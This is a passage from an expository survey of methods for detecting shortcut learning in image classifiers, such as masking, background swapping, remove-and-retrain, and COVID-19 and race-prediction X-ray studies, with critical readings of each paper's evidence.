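In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) use token dropping to test whether a classifier relies on anything outside the object. They drop one of the 196 tokens at a time and record how far the confidence in the correct class falls. Their first index divides the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for tokens inside it. The second divides the largest fall outside the box by the largest fall inside. If the largest fall inside is 0.03, and the largest outside is 0.12, from a token with a watermark, the second index is 4. A value above 1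 means that the token whose removal lowers confidence most is outside the box.

On ImageNet, the training method substantially affected these indices even when the architecture was the same. In several models, predictions for many images of certain classes depended strongly on tokens outside the box, and watermarks were one common cause. The second index can mislead when objects are small. If an object covers 20 tokens, the remaining 176 have far more chances to produce a large value by accident. Dropping one token at a time can also miss a cue that spans several patches.

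Another approach keeps the fill as it is and corrects the network's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) fits a small correction step to pairs of predictions, one on the clean picture and one on the masked version. The correction works with any network architecture, but it can't restore information the mask covered or remove a cue the mask left behind.

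### Layer masking and the shape of the hole

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) developed layer masking, a method close to token dropping for convolutional networks. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, it fills a thin strip just inside the border of the masked region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't respond to a sharp edge. After the convolution, it treats a position as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and sets the others to zero before the next layer. The final averaging step includes only the visible positions, so if 10 of 49 are missing, the network averages over the remaining 39.

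The table shows how accurate a ResNet-50 remained as more 16-pixel squares were removed. Each figure is the accuracy, from 0 to 1, averaged over the whole range from nothing removed to everything removed.

| Replacement | Random order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

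When parts of the image were covered with black squares, removing random parts hurt the classifier more than removing the most relevant parts first, so the damage can't be a measure of relevance. The most relevant squares tend to form one connected block, while random squares are scattered across the image. With layer masking, removing the most relevant parts first did more damage, as expected, and accuracy stayed above 70% with half of the squares removed at random.

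The shape of a blanked region can also reveal what was in it. A black patch in the outline of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, and since many sunglasses are black, the color may add to the resemblance. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered each object with a mask of its own shape, then cut the mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, and measured accuracy again. With layer masking, the ResNet was least accurate under the object-shaped mask and most accurate under the broken one, which they take as a sign that it relied least on the outline. However, the broken mask also uncovers parts of the object, and a network that handles blanked regions better will make better use of those parts.

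The fill colour caused the opposite error. With the bird blacked out, the network often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse", so a researcher would overestimate how much the network needs the bird and underestimate how well it can classify the image from the background. Training with grey patches made the network more tolerant of grey fills but didn't stop it from using the outline.

Balasubramanian and Feizi say that dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to the mask's shape. But the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, so the network could in principle still detect the outline of the gap. A simple precaution is to mask a plain rectangle somewhat larger than the object, though this also hides some background.

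### Swapping the background in ImageNet-9

Backgrounds are too large to blank out without making the picture very strange, so Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, replaced them with backgrounds from other pictures. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. They cut out the objects with an automatic segmentation tool and pasted them onto the new backgrounds, which came from the same class as the object in the Mixed-Same version and from a random class in Mixed-Rand. For a background-only version, they covered the object's bounding box with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided learned inpainting because of the flower-and-insect problem.

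The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all the ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad ones. Guessing uniformly at random would give 11.1%.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Same-class background | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Random-class background | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

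The ImageNet network's accuracy is 19.9 points lower with random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand) than on unaltered pictures, but it loses 13.9 of those points even when the new background comes from the right class (Mixed-Same). Rough edges, traces of the old background and odd combinations of object and scene probably explain most of that 13.9-point loss. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on the background by the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 6.0 points for this network and 14.3 for the one trained on nine classes. Across all their networks, the gap was 6–14 points with ImageNet training and 13–22 points with the nine classes. In their tests, neither finer classes nor more data explained much of this difference.

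A misleading background lowers accuracy more than a missing one. The network trained on nine classes scored 84.1% with a black background, 75.6% with a random one, and 71.2% when the background always came from one particular wrong class. Blanking the background removes evidence, and swapping it can also add evidence for another class, so the size of the drop depends on whether the researcher blanks or swaps.

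Two of the headline figures need some qualification. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network name the background's class. As with the best of 324 crops, one success among many attempts was enough to count, though the single most misleading insect background fooled the network on 52% of the other objects. Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35% of pictures require their background for a correct answer. They counted pictures that the network got right in the original and wrong on a random background, without subtracting errors caused by cutting and pasting. That network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% even with backgrounds from the same class, so editing may account for roughly a third of the 35%.

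The background-only pictures also contain some information about the object. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on them, twice the chance rate. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the visible size of the filled box, and its position may also help. A black silhouette reveals more than a black box. The network trained on nine classes scored 55.8% with the silhouette and 34.0% with the box, although the box also hides more of the background.

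*LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduces a method for training image encoders on captioned pictures and uses the dataset to compare it with two established methods, InfoNCE and SigLIP. Accuracy fell by 17.2 points with the new method, 18.7 with InfoNCE and 18.1 with SigLIP when random backgrounds replaced the originals. Some of each drop comes from the editing itself. Subtracting the drop on backgrounds from the same class, to correct for this, leaves gaps of 11.3, 12.1 and 11.1 points, so SigLIP has the smallest gap instead of the new method. The three encoders seem to rely on backgrounds about equally, and about as much as many networks did in 2020.

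An average over classes can also hide large differences between them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds and found large drops for some classes and small ones for others. The same classes tended to have the large drops in each version, which suggests that the cause lies more in the dataset than in any one network.

### Masking the regions that a map picks out

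The ImageNet-9 researchers knew in advance which region to test. Achara, Manickam and colleagues first looked for the regions and then masked them in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026). They trained networks on deliberately imbalanced data. In their face photographs, for instance, hair colour corresponded to gender in nine out of ten cases.

To find the shortcut regions, they trained two more networks for each dataset, one to predict hair colour from balanced data and one to predict gender. They then used an attribution method to estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to each network's answer, which gave a map for each network. They counted a region as a shortcut if the suspect network's map resembled the gender network's map there in ways that the balanced network's map couldn't explain. They counted it as relevant to the task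 if the suspect network's map resembled the balanced network's in ways that the gender network's couldn't explain.

They sorted the maps into eight recurring patterns per dataset, because an average over all pictures can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. For faces, the task regions were mostly hair, and the shortcut regions were lower, around clothing and background. For chest X-rays, the task regions were the lungs, and the shortcut regions were the breast shadow and areas below the lungs.

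The masking test divided each picture into 256 cells and masked 32 of them. The table shows by how many percentage points a ResNet-50's accuracy changed with maps from the recurring patterns.

| Dataset | Shortcut cells | Random cells | Task cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | −0.7 | −2.4 | −10.5 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | +0.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | +1.3 | −8.7 | −26.5 |
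| Camelyon17 (tissue) | −4.1 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | −0.3 | −3.6 | −2.5 |

On faces and birds, masking the task cells did far more damage than masking an equal area of random cells elsewhere, so those maps mark regions the network relies on. On tissue the difference is negligible, and on skin lesions masking random cells did more damage.

The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. If the network relies on a shortcut, masking it should narrow the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. Masking with these maps narrowed the gap for only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network. One was the ResNet on chest X-rays, where the gap narrowed by 5.9 points, but random masks narrowed it by 5.7.

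The random mask also isn't quite neutral, because it excluded the strongest shortcut cells but could include task cells, while the shortcut mask excluded the strongest task cells. Random masking should therefore do more damage than shortcut masking even if the shortcut map is meaningless. Achara and colleagues say their masking tests aren't conclusive, because masking can introduce a distribution shift.

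### Removing a cue inside the network

Some researchers intervene on a network's internal states instead of its input. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how deep in the network this kind of local removal still works. They used two datasets with known shortcuts, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. For each original image, they made a matching one without the shortcut, for example by changing the background and keeping the bird.

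They ran the same network on both pictures and saved its internal states at every layer. Let h⁺ be the states at one layer for the original, h⁻ the states for the cue-free picture, and M a mask that marks where the cue was. They built a mixed set of states,

h = (1 − M) ⊙ h⁺ + M ⊙ h⁻

and let the network finish its computation from there. The swap therefore replaces only the states at the cue's original location. They repeated it separately for each layer, always starting from the two intact runs, and computed

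W = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score for the cue-free picture)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with water in the background and 5 without. If an early swap lowers the score to 5.3, W is 2.7/3, or 0.9, so the swap undoes most of the cue's effect. If a late swap lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.1.

W fell to a low value and stayed there for several layers in 86–93% of cases, typically starting 57–66% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in". They also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's original location, and this share usually began to fall before W did. By the late layers, convolution or attention has carried information about the cue to other locations, so replacing the states at the original one no longer removes it.

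If a vision transformer reads its answer from the classification token, replacing patch tokens after the last layer can't change the answer, because the swap leaves the classification token alone. The patch tokens must therefore lose control over the answer at some point in the network, and the informative result is how early this happens.

Wang and Lu conclude that, beyond a certain depth, changing the states at a cue's original location is no longer enough to undo the cue's effect. Their subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, is easy to misread as saying that a network keeps using a cue after it has been removed from the picture. The experiment doesn't show that. Wang and Lu kept only the cases in which removing the cue from the picture lowered the score, and W measures each swap against the full effect of that removal.

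In their comparison of correction methods, removing the cue at the input raised accuracy on Waterbirds for the worst combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.8% to 94.1%. Their own method, which rebuilds the states at a well-chosen layer before lock-in, reached 93.8% for the worst combination and 96.3% on average. A researcher who blanks a few late-layer positions inside a network and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the cue had no effect.

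### When the test set overlaps the training set

A removal test can also mislead because of how the data was split. *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)* (Dabo, Linardi and Paris, 2026) studies maps of crops and land cover made from hyperspectral images, which record a hundred or more wavelengths instead of three colours. The classifier gets a small patch, often 7 by 7 pixels, and names what is at the central pixel. The surrounding pixels are there only as context.

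Each of the three datasets is a single large scene, and researchers commonly assign its pixels to training and testing at random. The 7 by 7 patches around two neighbouring pixels share 42 of their 49 pixels, so a test patch can be nearly identical to a training patch. Dabo and colleagues instead trained on the right side of the scene and tested on the left, omitting a margin at the boundary so that no pixel appeared in both sets. On Indian Pines, a scene of farmland, accuracy fell from 96% to 39% for SpectralFormer, a transformer, and from 100% to 65% for SSRN, a convolutional network.

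Dabo and colleagues then set the central pixel to zero in every wavelength and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. With separate areas, it fell for every model they tested this way, but with random sampling it hardly changed. They conclude that the overlap lets networks rely on spatial shortcuts and obscures the role of the target region.

That is a plausible reading, but a near-zero effect has other explanations. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same crop, so they can make up for the missing one. When a network is almost certain of its answer, its raw score can also fall a good deal before its probability changes. The comparison also involves different trained networks and test areas, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the overlap. It does at least show that a removal test on leaked data can't establish that a region is unimportant.

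Dabo and colleagues treat the results for the larger squares as uninterpretable because those squares removed too much of the input. Zeroing a 5 by 5 square erases about half of a 7 by 7 patch, and it erases the entire input of one network, which used 5 by 5 patches.

### Blanking an equal area elsewhere

What the hyperspectral experiment lacks is a comparison with other pixels. If zeroing a pixel near the corner of the patch lowers the probability as much as zeroing the central one, the network is reacting to a hole and not to the loss of the target. Every removal test needs this control. The researcher blanks a region of the same size and shape, with the same fill, somewhere else in the same pictures, and computes

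net effect = drop for the chosen region − average drop for the control regions

Suppose an X-ray classifier is 90% accurate. Blanking the corner with the metal token lowers its accuracy to 78%, and blanking each of the other corners lowers it to 88%, 87% and 89%. The net effect is the 12-point drop for the token's corner minus the average 2-point drop for the others, or 10 points. If blanking the other corners had lowered accuracy to 79%, 77% and 78%, the net effect would be zero, and the 12-point drop would not be evidence that the classifier relies on the token.

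Because of padding, the control regions should be as far from the edge as the chosen region. They should also form the same pattern, since removing scattered squares can hurt the network's performance more than removing one block of equal area. Control regions that cover the object will hurt performance for a different reason and make removing the chosen region look harmless by comparison, so the researcher should report placements on and off the object separately. It also helps to list the labels the network gives after each removal, because a sudden run of labels like "maze" and "crossword" suggests that the network is responding to the fill.

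If an object or background covers more than half of the frame, the rest of the image is too small to blank an equal area as a control. The control then has to alter the same region. In ImageNet-9, for example, the researcher makes the same cut and pastes in a background from the same class as the object.

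## Training a new classifier on part of the image

Blanking an equal area elsewhere shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the hole itself, but the network still has to classify pictures unlike any in its training set. In a fresh-training test, the researcher avoids this problem by altering the training and test pictures in the same way, then training a new network on the altered training set and measuring its accuracy on the altered test set. The new network has seen grey squares or missing corners during training, so unfamiliar input can't explain a low score.

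Training a new classifier on part of the image does not show which parts the original classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia entirely from the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. If a researcher blanks out the corner, this classifier can only guess. But a new classifier trained on scans without the corner may learn to use the lungs and do almost as well as the original did, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the original hardly used the corner. Conversely, a new classifier trained on the corner alone will learn to use the token even if the original does not use it, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the original relies on it.

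Shamir's experiments on face backgrounds were tests of this kind, and so is a matched reversal, where the new network learns from reversed input.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned fresh training into a standard procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They wanted to evaluate attribution methods. The procedure works like this:

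1. Train a network on ordinary pictures.
2. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of each picture, with the mean colour.
4. Train a new network on the altered pictures, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat the training five times, average the results, and compare them with the results of removing the same number of pixels at random.

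If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does with random removal.

A ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.5% on pictures with a random 90% of the pixels removed. New networks trained on pictures with 90% of the pixels missing scored 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost points, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliar input. The remaining pixels were scattered over the whole scene, as in the experiments with sparse pixel subsets, so this result doesn't mean that any tenth of a picture is enough.

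Three common attribution methods did worse than random. New networks trained without the pixels these methods ranked as most important were more accurate than those trained without randomly chosen pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two methods that combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the procedure on artificial data where they knew the right answer. Each example has 16 features:

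x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends only on whether the signal z is positive. Only the first four features contain the signal, because the other weights in a are zero. The weights in d spread one random disturbance, η, over all 16 features, and ε is independent noise. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 features without signal first. The accuracy of a linear model fell early without retraining, but with retraining it stayed high until they began to remove the four informative features. They concluded that the test without retraining makes a bad ranking look good.

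The original model uses the 12 blanked features. They contain the disturbance without the signal, so a least-squares model uses them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Blanking them disrupts this subtraction, so the resulting drop in accuracy is evidence that the original model relies on them. The retrained model's steady accuracy shows that a new model can manage with the remaining four features.

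Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate isn't the one that produced the ranking. They argue that if accuracy drops anyway, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This argument is plausible when the ranking comes from the original network, but less so when a researcher chose the region independently. If accuracy doesn't drop, the rest of the picture may contain the same information. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduces another attribution method, uses remove-and-retrain but describes it as testing the dataset's key features more than a particular model.

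### Information in the mask

As with the sparse pixel subsets, a new network can learn the class from the pattern of the holes. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the network's accuracy then no longer measures how much information the removal destroyed. This may be one reason common attribution methods did worse than random, since random holes reveal nothing about the class.

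Rong and colleagues analysed this leakage mathematically and proposed an alternative called Remove and Debias, or ROAD. It fills each hole with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus a little noise, so that the mask is hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. The original network must then classify altered pictures again, but they look more natural than pictures with blank holes. Researchers are still concerned about leakage, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a ROAD evaluation specifically to limit it.

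A simple precaution when training a new classifier to test one region is to blank the same rectangle in every picture, because a mask that never changes can't reveal the class. A mask that follows the exact outline of the lungs in an X-ray, by contrast, would still show how large they are and how much room the heart takes up between them.

### COVID-19 scans with the lungs covered

Medical imaging has some of the clearest examples of fresh-training tests, partly because researchers often know where the disease should be visible. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained detectors on scans of COVID-19 patients from one public collection and scans of other people from different collections. Narin and colleagues, for example, reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 scans and 50 healthy scans, but the healthy scans came from a collection of children's X-rays. A classifier could do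 well on this set by telling adults from children.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how easily a network can recognise which collection a scan came from without the lungs. They resized each scan to 360 pixels on its shorter side and covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. Then they trained AlexNet to classify the covered scans by source, using four collections. One was the public COVID-19 collection, which then had 144 frontal scans.

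They measured the result with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the class sizes. The AUC was 0.93 to 0.99 for the COVID-19 collection against each of the others. But AUC measures only the ranking, and the network assigned just 88 of the 144 COVID-19 scans to the right collection.

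Even the black square could reveal a scan's original proportions, because the researchers squeezed every scan into a square of 227 by 227 pixels after adding it. On a scan of 360 by 450 pixels, the black square becomes a rectangle of about 189 by 151. In another run, they cropped the scans to similar proportions, evened out the contrast, and used a 240-pixel black square. The AUC was still 0.92 to 0.97, so proportions were probably not the main cue, though the smaller black square may have made up for some lost information.

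Maguolo and Nanni then trained new networks to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the others, and tested them on held-out COVID-19 scans and the remaining collection. The lungs were still covered, so a fair setup should have given an AUC near 0.5. Instead, the AUC was 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the collections, and 0.36 to 0.42 for the children's scans, depending on how they split the COVID-19 scans. The networks labelled nearly every scan as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the children's scans looked even less like the training negatives than the COVID-19 scans did, which would explain an AUC below 0.5.

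These experiments show that many detectors could have scored well without using the lungs. Because every network in the experiments was trained on covered scans, the results don't show that any particular detector did so.

### Testing COVID-19 detectors without retraining

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors on whole scans, as published systems were, and then tested them without retraining. One training set combined 408 scans from the public COVID-19 collection with 112,120 negative scans from a hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. The other used positive and negative scans from the same region of Spain.

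Both detectors had an AUC of about 0.99 on new scans from their own sources, but DeGrave and colleagues measured only 0.70 to 0.76 on scans from the other set. The detectors had lost about half of their advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Performance also dropped with simpler networks, and when a scan counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Taking both classes from one region didn't solve the problem either.

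To find out what the detectors used, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers, the letters that show left or right, between a positive and a negative scan. The swap raised the detector's estimated probability that the negative scan was positive from about one in a million to about one half. The positive scan's probability only fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, so its label stayed the same. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive scan's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative scan's score more.

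In another test, moving the shoulders of a negative scan to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive scans, raised the detector's estimated probability that the scan was positive from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. The detector still classified the scan correctly.

These interventions show that the detectors used the markers and the position of the shoulders, which Maguolo and Nanni's test could not show. The fall in AUC on outside scans doesn't identify the region a detector relied on, and a good AUC on those scans wouldn't rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in scans from other hospitals too. If these are related to COVID-19 status in both the training scans and the outside scans, a detector can use them and still do well on the outside scans.

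*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a narrower way to check a dataset. Its "shortcut detectives" are networks that are each built to detect one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive scans from the negative ones, any classifier could use that cue. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method can't rule out shortcuts based on cues the detectives weren't built to detect.

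### Predicting race from one ninth of a scan

The COVID-19 shortcuts were partly visible, but some cues are spread over the whole image and people can't see them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which clinical experts generally can't do. On X-rays, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

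The researchers then tried to find where in the scan the information was, using both newly trained and fixed networks. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, gives the detailed results for MIMIC-CXR, a large public set of chest X-rays.

| Test pictures | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One of nine cells blanked | Trained anew on such pictures | 0.90–0.91 |
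| Only one of nine cells, enlarged | Trained anew on such pictures | 0.60–0.88 |
| Lungs removed | Fixed, trained on whole scans | 0.85–0.87 |
| Lungs only | Fixed, trained on whole scans | 0.68–0.74 |
| Region highlighted by an attribution map covered | Fixed, trained on whole scans | 0.79–0.88 |

Blanking any one cell of a 3 by 3 grid made almost no difference to a new network, so the information can't come only from something in a single cell, such as a marker in the top right corner. When a new network received only one cell, the AUC was 0.87 to 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 to 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. According to Gichoya and colleagues, one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole, but that describes the top row better than the other two.

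The fixed network did much better without the lungs than with only the lungs. This might be because most of the information is outside the lungs, or because lungs-only scans are very unfamiliar to a network trained on whole scans. A new network trained on lungs alone would show how much information they contain, but the study doesn't include one.

Banerjee and colleagues also shrank the scans to 4 by 4 pixels and trained new networks on them. The AUC was still 0.63 to 0.66, although each scan consisted of only 16 brightness values. Part of the cue therefore seems to be in the overall pattern of light and dark. Crops from many places could preserve some of that pattern, which may help explain why no region stands out. Training a new classifier on a crop can show that the crop is informative, but not that the information is specific to that region.

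The cue's origin remains uncertain. Gichoya and colleagues found that age, sex, disease and body measurements together predicted race with an AUC of only about 0.65, far below the AUC from the images themselves. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos were weaker and didn't generalize well to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through known differences between the patient groups.

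A network can learn to predict race when trained to do so, but a network trained to diagnose disease may not use race. Banerjee and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a network trained to detect disease, then trained a new last layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.86, so the disease detector's features contained information about race. But its original last layer may not use that information.

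### Cropping and masking against racial shortcuts

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tested whether removing parts of the scan before training makes a disease detector less likely to pick up race. They trained one detector on whole scans, one on scans with everything masked except the lungs and a margin around them, and one on scans cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. They trained a fourth on whole scans with local contrast adjusted by a method called CLAHE. They then froze each detector and trained a new last layer to predict race. All the training scans came from MIMIC-CXR, and the outside test scans came from CheXpert, another large public set. The table shows average AUCs over five training runs.

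| Preprocessing | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Masking lowered the AUC for race most on the outside scans, but it also made the detector worse at finding disease. Cropping had a smaller effect on race and hardly affected diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning, and note that it avoids the abrupt edges of a mask, which a network could use as a new shortcut.

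The evidence for that conclusion is limited. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping didn't reduce the AUC for race. The lower value on CheXpert could mean that the detector contains less information about race, or only that the new last layer, which learned from MIMIC-CXR, works less well on scans from other sources. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035. Sutariya and Petersen note that a network that can learn race doesn't necessarily use it.

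### Comparing three networks with OSCAR

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, a method that uses newly trained networks to audit an existing one. If the auditor suspects that a disease detector uses a patient's sex, OSCAR compares the detector itself, a balanced detector trained on data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and a sex predictor. The later work that sorted shortcut maps into recurring patterns and then masked the regions they highlighted is based on OSCAR and compares the same three kinds of network.

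For every test picture, OSCAR divides each network's attribution map into cells, averages the values in each cell, and ranks the cells from most to least important. It then takes each cell's median rank over all the pictures, which gives one ranking per network.

If the audited detector and the sex predictor rank the cells similarly, they may be using the same cues. But both might also favour the middle of the chest simply because most of the information is there. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that the balanced detector's ranking can explain. With T for the audited detector, S for the sex predictor, B for the balanced detector, and r for the correlation between two rankings, it is

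r_TS·B = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Suppose r_TB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5. If r_TS is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the balanced detector accounts for all of the similarity. If r_TS is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72.

Achara and colleagues tried this on deliberately skewed data. Fluid around the lungs coincided with one sex in all but 50 of 10,000 training chest X-rays. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero, while accuracy rose for the group with the lowest accuracy. On face photographs, where hair colour coincided with gender, the correlation started even higher and eventually became negative.

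They also tested whether a simple classifier could read sex or gender from the audited network's internal features. For ResNet-50 on X-rays, the AUC was 0.924 with the most skewed data and 0.909 with balanced data, a small difference given that the network's reliance on the shortcut should have changed a great deal. For InceptionV3, it fell further, from 0.877 to 0.758. The ResNet-50 result is good evidence that finding an attribute in a network's features doesn't show that the network relies on it.

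OSCAR's evidence is also indirect. It assumes that the maps are accurate, that the images line up, and that the balanced network is a reasonable reference, though not necessarily free of shortcuts. Two networks can also use the same cell for different reasons. The researchers calculate significance by shuffling the cells, which ignores that neighbouring cells usually have similar ranks, so the p-values are probably too small.

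Intervening on the audited network gives stronger evidence. Just before the final pooling layer, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspected shortcut cells and increased that of the task cells. On faces, ResNet-50's accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they made the adjustments at random places instead, accuracy averaged 21.1%. On X-rays, ResNet-50's accuracy for the worst-performing group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. The evidence that the network relies on the mapped regions is therefore much stronger for faces than for X-rays, even though the correlations were high for both.

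### From an available shortcut to one the model takes

Suppose a new network trained only on the corners of X-rays detects a disease in new patients with an AUC of 0.70, and the difference from chance (0.50) is well outside the margin of error. The corners then contain information about the label in this dataset, and a network trained on whole scans could use it. That information is a shortcut if the corners have no medical connection to the disease. This needs checking, because a corner may show a tube or an unusual posture related to how ill the patient is.

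To test whether a deployed model takes the shortcut, the researcher has to keep its weights fixed and change its input. One way is to swap corners between positive and negative scans, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, and to swap other patches of the same size as a control. If the model's scores move with the corners much more than with the control patches, the model uses the corners. If they don't, the shortcut may have little influence on the scores for these scans, but the model could still use it when the lungs are hard to read.

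An AUC near 0.5 for the new network would be reassuring but not conclusive. Another network with a different design, more training data or a higher resolution might find a cue that this one missed.

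## Mirroring the image and turning it upside down

Mirroring is a gentler change to a trained classifier's input than cropping or blanking, because it removes no part of the picture. In a picture W pixels wide, with columns numbered from 0, it moves each pixel from column c to column W − 1 − c in the same row.

Mirroring an image left to right moves an object on the left to the right and reverses the handedness of everything in the image, so writing runs backwards and a watch on the left wrist seems to be on the right one. The colours stay the same, as do each object's area, its height in the frame and its distance from the nearest side edge. The central column stays in place if the image's width is an odd number of pixels, while in an image 224 pixels wide the two middle columns trade places.

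Mirroring would be an ideal test of the star-and-moon network's location rule, because it puts each shape where the other was in training, so a network following the rule would misclassify every picture. Mirroring would not reveal the pixel-counting shortcut, which gives the same answers on mirrored pictures.

### Why unchanged accuracy proves little

Classifiers of ordinary photographs usually do about as well on mirrored pictures as on the originals. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) tested four networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Mirroring lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.22 percentage points and that of the other three by less than 0.1. These networks may still rely on a particular region of the image.

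Many developers add mirrored copies of the pictures to the training set. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes this as one of the simplest and most effective forms of augmentation, especially for CIFAR and ImageNet, though unsafe for digits and text. Suppose a metal token in the top left corner of an X-ray predicts pneumonia. The mirrored copies have the same label but show the token in the top right corner, so the classifier learns to use it in both places. It then passes the mirror test even though it still relies on the token. Mirrored copies do remove the shortcut in the star-and-moon pictures, because each shape then appears in all four quarters.

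A classifier can also recognise a cue on either side without such training. With global average pooling, for example, the token can produce much the same average in either corner. A classifier that relies on the middle of the frame, or on how high up an object is, gets nearly the same evidence after mirroring.

Accuracy can stay the same while many of a classifier's answers change. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 0.22 percentage points, which means it got 111 fewer pictures right. It could have got 111 pictures newly wrong and none newly right, or 1,111 newly wrong and 1,000 newly right. The share of pictures whose predicted label changed would distinguish these cases.

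### When the reversal changes the right answer

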